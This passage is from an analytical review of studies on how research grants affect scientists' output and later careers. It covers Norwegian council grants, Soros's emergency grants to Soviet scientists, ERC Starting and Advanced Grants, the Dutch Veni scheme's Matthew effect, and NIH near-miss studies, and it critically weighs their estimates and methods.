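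Adda and colleagues tried to settle this by analyzing only people who applied in 2014. With the same band of 1.5 grade points, they estimated a gain of 5.1 articles, close to their preferred figure. But only 721 observations remained and the standard error was 4.0, so the result is also consistent with a gain of one article or none. Of the seven bandwidths they tried, only the narrowest gave an effect on articles that was significant even at the 10 percent level. They report this check only for 2014.

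A more informative check compares winners and losers whose panels had all agreed on a grade of 6. It assumes that the boards' choice among them was as good as random after adjusting for recorded differences. Winners had about 99 earlier publications and losers about 98, which makes the assumption easier to believe, although the winners' average grades were still somewhat higher. With the adjustment for year, a grant added 1.18 articles (confidence interval 0.1 to 2.2).

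The ordinary regression on the whole sample, also adjusted for application year, gave a gain of 1.5 articles. With that adjustment, three methods put the gain between 1.2 and 1.5 articles, a rise of 11 to 16 percent. This range is more believable than estimates of around 5 articles.

### A larger gain for experienced researchers

Adda and colleagues split researchers by the time since their first publication, which could be a doctoral thesis. A grant added 6.03 articles for those who had first published at least ten years earlier and 3.52 for the rest. The difference of 2.5 articles is about twice its standard error. Among NSF economists, by contrast, the most junior group appeared to gain most.

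These estimates do not adjust for the year of application, so both are probably too high. The gap between them may also be too large, because if recorded output rose or fell from year to year by the same percentage for everyone, the error, measured in articles, would be larger for people who publish more. The gap nearly disappears when output is weighted by citations, with a gain of 322 for the experienced group and 270 for the others. That difference is less than half its standard error.

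Adda and colleagues warn that the smaller gain for less experienced researchers may be temporary, because these researchers probably hold more training grants. The NIH fellowship results fit this, because the estimated gain was at least as large in years six to ten as in the first five.

They also did not account for grant size. If experienced researchers received larger grants, they could have gained more articles in total but fewer per krone. A large grant can pay for doctoral students, whose articles often carry the supervisor's name too. The study counts each article in full for every author, so a professor with a big group can gain several articles from a grant without writing more herself.

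The ranking could also reverse in percentage terms. The experienced group's gain is 1.7 times the other group's, so the less experienced have the larger percentage gain if experienced researchers would publish more than 1.7 times as much without a grant. Adda and colleagues do not report what each group would have published without a grant, but the percentage gains can be calculated for any assumed ratio between the two. The table below assumes that the groups are equal in size and that their overall average without a grant is 9.07 articles.

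| Normal output of experienced researchers, relative to the others | Rise for experienced researchers | Rise for less experienced researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 57% | 47% |
| 2 times | 50% | 58% |
| 3 times | 44% | 78% |

Other Norwegian data show that it matters a great deal who the less experienced applicants were. In *Age and scientific performance*, Aksnes, Rorstad and colleagues (2011) found that academics aged 55 to 64 at the four main universities published about three times as much as those in their early thirties. They divided credit for each publication equally among its authors, and older researchers had fewer co-authors, so counting whole articles would give a lower ratio. Much of the difference also comes from the many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the younger group.

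*The higher the position, the more publications for both genders*, an article on the Norwegian research website Kifinfo, likewise reports that professors publish three times as much as doctoral research fellows. But associate professors publish only 20 to 30 percent less than professors, so professors publish 1.25 to 1.4 times as much as associate professors. Lead grant applicants probably resemble associate professors more than doctoral fellows. If so, experienced researchers would also gain more in percentage terms, but a large share of postdoctoral applicants could easily reverse that result.

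### Open and targeted programmes

Some of the council's programmes accept proposals on any subject and select mainly for scientific excellence. Others target a field or a practical problem, such as food safety or environmentally friendly energy. Adda and colleagues estimated that a grant added 6.6 articles in the open programmes and 4.3 in the targeted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

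They found a clearer difference when they weighted publications by the journal's influence, a score based on how often other influential journals cite its articles. On this scale a grant added 18.6 units in the open programmes and 8.8 in the targeted ones, a difference about twice its standard error. Each publication's weight is its journal's score plus one, so the measure also rises with the number of publications. But the difference in the number of publications is too small to explain most of the gap, so the open grants seem to have led to more work in influential journals.

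These estimates again lack the adjustment for year. They also don't show that opening a targeted programme to all subjects would improve its results, because the two kinds of programme attract different applicants and a targeted grant may produce useful work that influential journals do not publish. Adda and colleagues cite a study by Lanser and colleagues that found the opposite at a Dutch technology funder, where thematic calls raised publications and an open programme did not. A funder that targets a subject may mainly want more work on it. But RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland moved researchers to new topics more than open ones did.

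Results by discipline are less stable. In the regression discontinuity estimates, a grant added 8.5 articles in medicine, 6.9 in mathematics and natural sciences, 4.3 in technology and 1.2 in social science. Among applicants with a grade of 6, there was still a clear gain of 3.6 articles in mathematics and natural sciences. The estimate for medicine fell to 1.5, and the one for technology became slightly negative, though neither differs clearly from zero.

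### A year's pay for Soviet scientists

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had one of the largest scientific workforces in the world. The state funded research institutes directly, without competitions for grants. Public money for science collapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Many leading scientists went abroad, and thousands of others left science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002).

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced a foundation that would spend $100 million over two years on scientists in the former Soviet Union. Physics Today reported his claim that this equalled 20 percent of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate of the time. Scientists had few other sources of support. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that, about three years later, other donors had still not followed with more permanent grants.

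In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) found that the foundation's emergency grants, which went to more than 28,000 scientists, more than doubled the publications of scientists at the margin of eligibility and kept some in science who would otherwise have left. Her working paper of the same title, Ganguli (2011), describes the design and estimates in detail.

Each grant was $500 in cash, about a year's salary for a scientist at the time. Applicants needed at least three articles published since 1988 in international journals or in about a hundred listed Soviet ones. They also had to declare that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had not worked abroad for more than three months that year, and would spend most of 1993 on research. Every applicant who met these conditions received the money, and nobody monitored how they used it. Many later said they had spent it on living costs.

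Ganguli compared scientists by the date of the oldest of their three articles, rather than comparing scientists with three articles to those with two, because a third article is itself a sign of a more productive researcher. Suppose two physicists have the same records, including two articles each in 1992, except for the year of their previous article. One published hers in 1988 and qualified for the grant, while the other published his in 1987 and did not.

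The sample has 543 scientists like the first physicist and 386 like the second. Scientists in both groups had published an average of about four articles from 1978 to 1986, and the groups did not differ clearly in field or in the year of their first article. Ganguli then fitted lines to data on a wider group of 2,602 scientists, whose oldest qualifying article appeared between 1983 and 1991. Meeting the eligibility cutoff raised the chance of receiving the grant by 13 percentage points.

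| | Scientists just below the line | Estimated effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Published at least once, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points |
| Published at least once, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |

The gain in articles from 1998 to 2002 is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 8-point rise in the share who published from 1994 to 1997 is not significant at all. Ganguli counted anyone who published at least one article in a period as having stayed in science, so emigrants who kept publishing count as having stayed, and researchers who kept working in their home country without publishing count as having left.

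Over the nine years, the $500 grant added an estimated 4.8 articles, at a cost of about $100 each. The cost was this low because Soviet scientists earned so little, so it is better to compare the grant with American funding in terms of salary. The emergency grant paid about one year's salary and added 1.9 articles in the first four years, while an NIH fellowship typically pays for two years and added 0.86 papers in five years.

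### How far to trust the doubling

Only 26 percent of the scientists just above the line appear in Ganguli's data as recipients, which is surprisingly few given that a short application brought a year's pay. Some scientists would not have met the conditions on income or travel, and others may not have heard of the programme in time. Ganguli may also have missed some recipients, because she had to match a list of names to a publication database and Russian names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet.

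If the data missed some grant recipients, the jump in funding at the cutoff would look too small and the effect of a grant too large. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a grant by 26 percentage points instead of 13, the gain from 1994 to 1997 would be about one article instead of 1.9, which would still be a rise of nearly 60 percent.

The estimated effect on citations also seems somewhat exaggerated. Articles that scientists just below the line published from 1994 to 1997 drew about 5 citations in total, and the estimate is that the grant added 41. A year's pay seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. The standard errors may also be too small, because Ganguli's scores are whole years and take only nine different values, which is few for the method she used to calculate the errors.

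She also compared how the output of the 929 scientists closest to the eligibility line changed after 1993. In one model, eligibility raised output by 20 percent, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. In the other, it added 0.07 articles a year, which was not significant. Eligibility raised the share of scientists who received the grant by only about 15 percentage points, so 0.07 articles a year implies roughly 4 articles per extra recipient over nine years. This is close to the main estimate, but any error from missed recipients would affect both.

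The large estimate of the grant's effect on staying in science is for 1998 to 2002, although a payment that kept people fed for a year should have had its clearest effect soon after 1993. Ganguli suggests that the grant kept scientists in touch with research until conditions improved, or encouraged them to expect more funding. Some did get more. The foundation later held a peer-reviewed competition that awarded $45 million to $50 million to about 900 projects, according to Webb in *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science*. Part of the long-run effect may therefore come from later grants that the first one helped scientists win.

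### Moscow and the rest of the country

Scientists in Moscow were more likely to find other funding, so the grant should have mattered less there. In the first four years, it added about 1.7 articles in Moscow and 2.0 elsewhere. From 1998 to 2002, the estimates were 1.4 in Moscow and 3.6 elsewhere. The grant also raised the share of scientists outside Moscow who published at least once in 1994 to 1997 by 38 percentage points, but had no clear effect on that share in Moscow.

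These results are in the direction the fallback explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 1.4 and 3.6 articles is smaller than its standard error. $500 also bought less in Moscow, and scientists there had better-paid jobs to move to. Both differences would reduce the grant's effect even if nobody in Moscow could replace the money.

### The older scientists near the line

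Ganguli gives no separate estimates by age for the $500 grant. The scientists near the cutoff had published their first article around 1976, about 17 years before the grant, so nearly all would probably count as experienced by the Norwegian definition. Their publication records were modest for such long careers, and few could have had other grants, unlike most R01 applicants.

A second payment gives some evidence about stronger and younger scientists. The foundation gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams whose leaders had published in the most cited journals. The leaders had to divide all of the money among their staff. Ganguli matched 1,027 of these leaders with similar scientists who had received only the $500. The leaders had published about 35 articles each before 1993, and the team grant raised their output by about 8 percent, again significant only at the 10 percent level.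 It had no effect on whether they stayed in science, since about 85 percent of each group published in the next four years.

To study the staff, Ganguli looked at the leaders' co-authors who had published only one article before 1993, assuming they were young. Those whose leader had won a team grant were 12 percentage points more likely to publish from 1994 to 1997, but the difference had almost disappeared by 1998 to 2002. The sample included only 456 of these co-authors, and Ganguli did not know which of them had received money, so this is weak evidence on whether younger scientists gained more or less than older ones.

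### Scarce funding and career stage

The table sets the regression discontinuity estimates for Norway and the former Soviet Union beside those for the NIH.

| Grant | Other funders | Typical recipient | Extra papers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH research grant (R01) | Many | Established researcher | 0.85 in five years | 6% |
| NIH fellowship (F32) | Several | Postdoctoral researcher | 0.86 in five years | 19% |
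| Norway, adjusted for year | Few | Mixed | 1.2 in three years | 14% |
| Norway, preferred estimate | Few | Mixed | 5.1 in three years | 57% |
| Soviet emergency grant | Almost none | Long career, few papers | 1.9 in four years | 116% |

The Soviet case is good evidence that a grant can greatly increase the output of people well past the start of their careers. Even if the true effect was only half as large, it was many times the percentage gain from an R01. But the scientists there didn't just lack fallback funding. They were also so poor that even a small sum could determine whether they continued their research. Ganguli concluded in 2017 that grants can have high returns when funding is low relative to the number of trained scientists, which is a claim about how little money people start with. A well-equipped professor who loses her only possible grant has no fallback funding either, but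 she keeps her salary and her laboratory.

Norway is closer to that situation. Adda and colleagues attribute the larger effects they found to the council's dominance, which leaves refused applicants with fewer alternatives than Americans have. After adjustment for year, however, the Norwegian gain is only about twice the R01's in percentage terms, and its confidence interval easily includes a gain as small as the R01's. This is weak support for the fallback explanation, much weaker than the headline 57 percent would provide.

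Adda and colleagues also did not measure what funding refused applicants received elsewhere. Those applicants could apply to the council again, and many probably had other projects under way. Langfeldt, Bloch and Sivertsen studied open grant schemes in Denmark and Norway in *Options and limitations in measuring the impact of research grants* (2015). They found that applicants held so many projects and grants that it was hard to isolate the output of any one. Winners' numbers of publications and highly cited papers still rose more than losers', but average citations showed no clear difference.

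Less experienced Norwegian researchers gained fewer articles from a grant than established ones did. If fallback funding decided who gains, they should have gained more, even in Norway, because established academics usually have permanent salaries and colleagues with grants, while a young researcher who is refused may have to leave. Perhaps the less experienced gained fewer articles because they were training or had smaller grants, or because a senior researcher with a large group can turn money into articles faster.

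The two cases support the claim that a grant has more effect where other money is scarce, but not the stronger claim that scarcity matters more than career stage. Testing the stronger claim would require comparing junior and senior applicants with the same chance of replacing a lost grant, and neither study recorded that chance. Early-career researchers do not always gain much from a grant, either. Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, found no significant effect of a Dutch grant that sends early-career researchers abroad on their publications, citations or chance of leaving academia.

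## Large grants to Europe's leading researchers: the European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme. Many of its applicants already have several other funders, which puts them in nearly the opposite position from the Soviet scientists. Applicants can propose work on any subject, and reviewers judge proposals on scientific excellence alone. The three main grants last up to five years and are for researchers at different career stages (European Research Council, *ERC Work Programme 2027*, 2026).

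| Competition | Who can apply | Maximum grant | Expected awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Grant | Up to 10 years after the doctorate | €1.5 million | 373 |
| Consolidator Grant | 5 to 15 years after the doctorate | €2 million | 296 |
| Advanced Grant | Anyone, but meant for established research leaders | €2.5 million | 311 |

Applicants can request up to €1 million in additional funding, or €2 million if they are moving to Europe to take up the grant. The ERC also expects to make about 80 larger awards, worth up to €7 million for one researcher or €10 million for a group of two to four.

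The evidence on the effects of these grants comes from the ERC's early years, when the Starting Grant was open to a wider range of researchers. Huber, Wegner and Neufeld (2015) report in *MERCI (Monitoring European Research Council's Implementation of Excellence)* that until 2012 anyone 2 to 12 years past the doctorate could apply, including professors. They also found that over 90 percent of applicants in the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering had published at least six articles in international journals. Starting Grant applicants count as early-career researchers in this report, but they were much further along in their careers than the NIH's postdoctoral fellows.

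### Finalists on either side of the line

*The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) covers the Starting and Advanced competitions from 2007 to 2013. In each round, expert panels read short versions of the proposals and rejected about 70 percent of them, then reviewed the rest in more depth and ranked them. The ERC funded each panel's list from the top until the money ran out, about halfway down, so roughly 15 percent of all applicants won. The losers in this study had passed the first review, so the panels had already judged them stronger than most applicants.

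The ERC funded applicants strictly in rank order, so all those above the cutoff and none below it won grants. This makes the regression discontinuity design simpler than at the NIH or in Norway, because the jump in outcomes at the cutoff doesn't have to be divided by a jump in the chance of funding. The sample contains 3,521 Starting Grant and 3,256 Advanced Grant applications. Ghirelli and colleagues followed the applicants' publications for up to nine years, about four years beyond the end of a typical grant. The records stop in April 2021, so the 2013 applicants have only about eight years of output.

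Before making the comparison, they removed 720 rejected applications from people who won an ERC grant in a later round, nearly a fifth of all the finalists' rejected applications, and then closed the gaps in the rankings. Jacob and Lefgren had kept such people in their NIH data. Removing them keeps work paid for by a later ERC grant out of the losers' output, but it also makes winners and losers less comparable, because only the losers are selected on how they did in later rounds. The people removed were probably stronger than the average loser, so this should exaggerate the benefit of a grant. The data on competitions end in 2013, so some of the remaining losers may have won ERC grants after that, which could make the benefit look smaller.

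### No clear gain at the cutoff

At the cutoff, neither type of grant had a statistically significant effect on the number of publications, the number in leading journals, or citations. This was true in every year of the follow-up.

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Ghirelli and colleagues show the later results only in plots, but they tabulate the same comparison for publications before the application. Advanced Grant winners just above the line had an estimated 20 fewer earlier publications than near misses, with a standard error of 15. Starting Grant winners had 0.8 more, with a standard error of 2.3. The later outcome is a running career total, so it includes these earlier differences. Even if the standard errors were no larger after nine years, a Starting Grant would have to add about 4.5 publications to produce a statistically significant result, and an Advanced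 Grant about 30. A gain of one paper, like the one Jacob and Lefgren estimated for an R01, would be too small to detect.

The check on earlier publications included applicants within five places of the cutoff. They made up about half of the Advanced Grant finalists and a third of the Starting Grant finalists, so they were not all borderline cases.

Physics was the only field with a significant gain at the cutoff. Starting Grants there raised the number of publications and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. But Ghirelli and colleagues tested five measures of output in 11 fields for two types of grant, which makes 110 combinations. If the grants had no effect, about five or six of these would look significant at the 5 percent level, so the physics result could easily be chance.

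They suggest that peer review may not be the best way to choose among applicants near the funding cutoff, and mention partial lotteries as a possible alternative. A lottery would save some of the work of ranking applicants who are hard to tell apart, but it would not make the grants more productive if none of those applicants gain much from winning.

### A gain for the top-ranked winners

Ghirelli and colleagues also used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's output changed after the award. If winners went from 5 papers a year to 7 and losers from 4 to 5, the estimated effect would be:

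(7 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 1 paper a year

The method allows for winners being more productive than losers from the start, but it assumes that without the grant, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. Ghirelli and colleagues compared all winners with the better-ranked half of the losing finalists, adjusting for earlier publications and h-index.

This comparison did find gains after nine years. Advanced Grant winners had more publications overall and more in the top 10 percent of journals. Starting Grant winners had more articles in the top 1 percent of journals and a higher h-index. The gains in publications were in chemistry, medicine, the earth and space sciences, and two groups of social science panels, one on institutions and behaviour and the other on the human mind. Ghirelli and colleagues point out that research in these fields is expensive. They grouped computer science,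 the field closest to much alignment research, with engineering, which is not among the fields with gains in publications.

They then split the winners into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked half and compared each half with the same losers. The lower half showed no significant gain in publications or citations, in line with the result at the cutoff. The upper half had more publications, more of them in leading journals, and a higher h-index. Ghirelli and colleagues conclude that top-ranked winners account for the gains in chemistry and the other fields. But they split the winners only with all fields combined, so they did not test that directly. They also did not compare the two halves with each other, which leaves open whether the halves differ.

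The two results are compatible because they describe different people. If a grant added six papers for each winner in the upper half and none for the rest, the average winner would gain three papers, but a comparison at the cutoff would show no effect. Zero would be the right estimate for the marginal grant, even though each winner in the upper half would produce six fewer papers if the programme closed.

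The result for top-ranked winners is much less trustworthy, because no top-ranked applicant lost. The only evidence on what they would have done without a grant comes from applicants the panels thought less promising. Suppose two researchers have each published five papers a year. One has a new method that is about to produce results, and the panel can see this in her proposal and ranks her first. The other narrowly misses. Without a grant, she would have published six papers a year from then on, and he would have stayed at five. If she wins and the money changes nothing, the difference-in-differences estimate of the grant's effect is still nine extra papers over nine years.

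Ghirelli and colleagues argue that the effect is causal because winners and losers were on similar trends before the award. In this example the earlier trends are identical, so that check would not detect the problem. The false gain would be largest for top-ranked winners and close to zero for those near the funding cutoff, which is the pattern Ghirelli and colleagues found. It would build up year by year in the running totals, so it might become statistically significant only after several years, as their estimates did.

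Another reason for doubt is that the top-ranked applicants, if they had lost, would probably have appealed more to other funders than the actual losers did. Comparing them with those losers therefore probably overstates the gain from winning. The top-ranked winners may still have gained, since the panels may be good at spotting ideas that need a lot of money, but this comparison is weak evidence that they did.

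### Starting and Advanced Grants compared

These results cannot show whether early-career or senior researchers gain more. Neither group clearly gained at the cutoff, and the estimate for senior researchers was much less precise. In the difference-in-differences analysis both groups gained, but on different measures, and Ghirelli and colleagues did not test whether the effect was larger for one group. They also left out Consolidator Grants, which began only in 2013. Because Starting Grant applicants already had substantial records, even a precise estimate for them would reveal little about doctoral students or new postdoctoral researchers.

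### What the losers found elsewhere

Ghirelli and colleagues measured later funding by counting the separate grants that applicants' papers acknowledged, including grants held by co-authors. Winners' papers acknowledged more EU grants. Ghirelli and colleagues interpret this as a Matthew effect, though part of the difference is automatic because the ERC grant is itself an EU grant. The total number of grants did not differ significantly at the cutoff. They infer that unsuccessful applicants made up the difference with national, regional or university money.

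This inference is shaky. The ERC grant alone should have given winners one more grant than losers, but the comparison could not reliably detect a difference that small. Before the application, the standard error for the total number of grants was already 0.9 for Starting Grants and 2.1 for Advanced Grants. Ghirelli and colleagues also had no reliable data on grant amounts, so losers could have had as many grants as winners but far less money.

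Huber and colleagues give more direct evidence on whether the projects needed ERC funding. They surveyed winning and rejected Starting Grant applicants from 2009 to 2011, receiving about 1,700 responses soon after the decision and 500 about two and a half years later, and interviewed 40 people. They concluded that researchers in the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering could have carried out their projects without the ERC grant, perhaps with small changes to fit a smaller budget. In the social sciences and humanities, the grant was often crucial to the project and to the researcher's career.

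Some rejected applicants said they had found other funding, including one whose project was approved by the Austrian Science Fund. Another had published the rejected work in a prestigious journal. An interviewee at a well-funded university said that colleagues had applied only because their superiors told them to. But 42 percent of rejected applicants said that paying for their own job was a strong reason for seeking more outside money, compared with 17 percent of winners. These are people's own accounts and the second survey was small, but they suggest that how much difference a grant would make varied a great deal among applicants in the same competition.

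### The case for large grants to leading researchers

Defenders of the ERC often point to what its grantees achieve. Research Professional News' *Results reaffirm impact of projects supported by EU's flagship funder* describes an independent review that judged 18 percent of a sample of projects to be breakthroughs and another 62 percent major advances. Budraitis, Dėlkutė and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation study on Excellent Science in the European Framework Programmes*, counted 90.9 publications per €10 million of ERC funding, or about 14 for a €1.5 million grant. Neither figure measures how much the grants added, because the ERC selects people who would probably have done important work anyway.

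A better argument is that publication counts leave out much of what large grants pay for. Budraitis and colleagues concluded that EU research funding from 2014 to 2020, of which the ERC was one part, supported larger teams and more complex and ambitious projects than national or regional money would have. Large grants also pay for training. Huber and colleagues found that four in five respondents sought outside funding mainly to pay staff, and a doctoral student's later work does not appear in a supervisor's publication record unless the supervisor is a coauthor. Starting Grant winners also spent 46 percent of their working time on research, about 10 percentage points more than rejected applicants. But rejected applicants train students too, and none of these studies counted how many more people winners trained because of their grants.

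Researchers measured the novelty of ERC applicants' papers by looking for unusual combinations of journals in the references. By that measure, Starting Grant winners took more risks than rejected finalists, partly because the finalists became more cautious after losing. Advanced Grant winners showed no clear increase in risk-taking, so this evidence gives less support to large grants for the most senior researchers. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, defended its record on risky research in Science|Business, arguing that the measure captures only one aspect of novelty.

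The benefits of risky research may also be too rare for these methods to detect. Suppose that a grant raises the chance of a landmark discovery from 1 percent to 2 percent. Among 500 winners and 500 losers near the funding line, the winners would make about 10 discoveries on average and the losers about 5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. At €1.5 million each, the 500 grants would cost €150 million per extra discovery. A funder might reasonably consider that good value, but none of these studies shows that an ERC grant raises the chance of such a discovery.

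## Early-career awards and later funding: the Dutch programme and its replications

Ghirelli and colleagues found that ERC winners went on to acknowledge more EU grants, and called this a Matthew effect. The name comes from a line in the Gospel of Matthew, "to those who have, more will be given". The sociologist Robert Merton applied it to research in 1968 in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, which drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to describe how famous scientists get more credit for a contribution than unknown ones. In research funding, the term refers to the tendency of early success to bring further success, beyond what merit explains. This effect is hard to separate from that of merit, because an able researcher is likely to win both a first grant and a second.

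### Narrow winners and near misses in the Netherlands

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, looked for the effect in a scheme of personal grants that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) has run since 2000. The Veni grant, for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, was worth up to €250,000. The Vidi, for mid-career researchers, was worth up to €800,000, and the Vici, for more senior researchers, was worth up to €1.5 million.

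Veni applicants in the years studied were at most three years past the doctorate, so they were at about the same stage as the NIH's postdoctoral fellows. Committees rank the applications in each field, and NWO funds them from the top until the money runs out. Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel studied the same scheme in *Up or out?* and found that NWO funded applications out of order in under 2 percent of cases, so the cutoff is almost as strict as the ERC's.

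Bol and colleagues compared applicants who finished one or two places above the Veni cutoff with those one or two places below it.

| | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career (Vidi) grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

They also added up what each person later won from the Vidi, the Vici and two ERC competitions. After four years, narrow winners had received an average of €40,000 more than near misses. After eight years, the gap was about €180,000, and narrow winners had received more than twice as much as near misses, not counting the Veni itself. The gap arose because more of the narrow winners won later awards, which were about the same size in both groups.

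Bol and colleagues found no significant difference in later funding between winners at neighbouring ranks, or between losers at neighbouring ranks. If ability explained the jump at the cutoff, similar jumps should have appeared between those ranks too. The best applicants still went on to receive about €450,000 more than the worst. The jump at the cutoff accounts for only 40 percent of that, and smaller differences across the ranking add up to the rest.

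### Why better research does not seem to explain it

A Veni might help its winner get a Vidi by paying for three years of good research that impresses the Vidi committee. Bol and colleagues doubt this because they found no jump in publications, citations or the h-index at the cutoff. Higher-ranked applicants had better records after the competition, but the relationship between rank and record had been the same before it.

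This check could easily miss a small gain. In another Dutch grant scheme, young researchers' five-year publication counts had a standard deviation of about 12 papers. Jacob and Lefgren found that NIH fellowships led to roughly one extra paper, which is less than a tenth of that. But one more paper would hardly make someone two and a half times as likely to win a mid-career grant, so the argument holds even if the Veni raised output slightly.

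Near misses won fewer Vidi grants partly because many of them never applied. The table's figures imply that 25 percent of the near misses who applied won (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied (26 ÷ 59). If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners, with their own success rate unchanged, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10, closing 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. If narrow winners had instead applied as rarely as near misses, with their own success rate unchanged, about 18 percent would have won instead of 26, closing 8 points. The difference in applications therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap.

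The rest comes from narrow winners succeeding more often when they applied. This is striking, because the near misses who tried again were probably the more confident and able ones. Bol and colleagues suggest that committees may treat an earlier award as a sign of quality, or that the grant may have given winners the time and resources to write a better proposal, which would not show up in a count of papers.

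### Staying in research

Bol and colleagues concluded that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain why near misses stopped applying. Gerritsen and colleagues, however, combined the three types of grant, followed people who applied from 2000 to 2008, and estimated that six years after applying, winners were 6 percentage points more likely to work in academia and 7 points more likely to be full professors. The two studies are compatible, since a 6-point difference in staying could not produce a 19-point gap in applications.

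Their estimate for later grants is much smaller than the one from Bol and colleagues. Winning raised the chance of a further grant from the scheme by 3 percentage points after four years and 5 after seven. The short follow-up probably explains some of the difference, since their data ended in 2009, when many Veni applicants were still a few years away from a Vidi.

After six years, however, winners were 10 percentage points less likely to have a permanent contract, and they earned no more than losers. Gerritsen and colleagues suspect that losers, who had no secured funding, started looking for permanent jobs sooner and may have accepted heavier teaching loads to get them.

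The Rubicon, the Dutch grant for research abroad that had no clear effect, comes even earlier in a career. It pays for up to two years and is open to people who have finished a doctorate within the past year. They can apply only once, so the comparison isn't complicated by refused applicants who win on a second attempt. Non and colleagues compared 873 applicants close to the cutoff and estimated that a grant lowered the chance of giving up publishing within five years by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 4.2) and raised the number of papers by 1.0 (standard error 1.0). They conclude that refused applicants find other ways to start a career. For example, these applicants can still apply for a Veni, which may be why losing at this stage does less damage.

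*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British awards, found that award winners received more money but did not clearly produce more research, as in the Dutch programme.

### Near misses who did better

Losing a grant competition may also have benefits. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang studied applications for the NIH's R01 grant from 1990 to 2005 by people who had first applied to the agency within the previous three years. Before the decision, the 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses did not differ clearly on any of 11 characteristics, including papers, citations and the standing of their universities.

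A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Disappearing meant neither applying for nor receiving another NIH grant, so some of these people may have continued doing research with other funding.

Near misses who stayed in the system published about as many papers as narrow winners, and their papers drew more citations. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the most cited 5 percent for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for narrow winners. Their papers averaged 32.3 citations within five years of publication, compared with 27.0 for narrow winners. In a fuzzy regression discontinuity estimate, narrowly missing funding raised the chance that a paper was among the most cited by 6.1 percentage points over ten years.

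The near misses did this with less money. Jacob and Lefgren had suggested that rejected R01 applicants replace the lost grant with money from other sources, but Wang and colleagues found little sign of this in grant databases. Narrow winners received more from the NSF in the first five years, and near misses received no more than narrow winners from other agencies. A search for grants in a person's own name would miss money from their university or a colleague's grant, so near misses may have replaced more of the lost funding than the databases show.

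Wang and colleagues considered two explanations for the near misses' higher citations. Failure might have taught them something or made them work harder. Or the weaker ones might have left, which would raise the average of those who remained without improving anyone's work.

Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation, selective exit, by removing narrow winners from the data until the same share of each group remained. They removed those who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, because removing them would raise the winners' average most. If selective exit explained the whole difference, the removal should have eliminated it. But near misses' papers still had 17 percent higher odds of being among the most cited, down from 25 percent. They concluded that selective exit explained at most part of the advantage. They also checked whether near misses had moved to new subjects,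 better-known co-authors or other universities, and none of these changes explained the difference.

### How reapplication can create the advantage

An invented example shows how the advantage could arise even if failure has no effect on anyone's work. Suppose 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners are equally able, and everyone writes the same number of papers. In each group, 20 people write papers that average 40 citations, and the other 80 write papers that average 20.

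Only the 20 losing applicants whose work is going best reapply, because losing discourages the rest. Fifty winners reapply regardless of how their work is going, including 10 of the 20 strongest winners.

| Average citations per paper | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24 | 24 |
| Only those who reapply | 40 | 24 |
| After removing the 30 weakest winners who reapplied | 40 | 30 |

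A study of people who reapply would find that near misses write much better papers than winners do. Removing the weakest winners narrows the gap but does not close it, because the study also leaves out 10 of the strongest winners, who never reapplied.

The removal test therefore depends on the assumption that everyone who would stay in the system after losing would also stay after winning. That assumption fails in the example because 10 strong people would reapply only if they lost. This could easily happen over a few years, since a winner with plenty of money has no need to reapply. But winning a grant seems less likely to make many strong researchers leave the NIH system over the ten years that Wang and colleagues studied. Selection could have produced their result, but the example doesn't prove that it did.

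### The same questions at six funders

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to make the same point about reapplication. They then repeated the Dutch and NIH analyses on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes from six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom.

Among all early-career applicants, 26 percent of those who won also won later-career funding from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Most of this difference arose because stronger applicants tend to win both times. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. In the statistical model, the probability that the early award had no positive effect was about 9 percent.

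Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues estimated one from the scores and decisions, then compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. If panels chose among borderline applicants for reasons that also mattered in later competitions, the comparison would overstate the award's effect on later funding.

The results near the line varied widely between funders.

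| Applicants near the line who later won funding | After losing | After winning |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (Bol and colleagues) | 10% | 26% |
| Six funders together | 18% | 20% |
| Luxembourg National Research Fund | 14% | 46% |
| Austrian Science Fund | 15% | 19% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | 50% | 38% |

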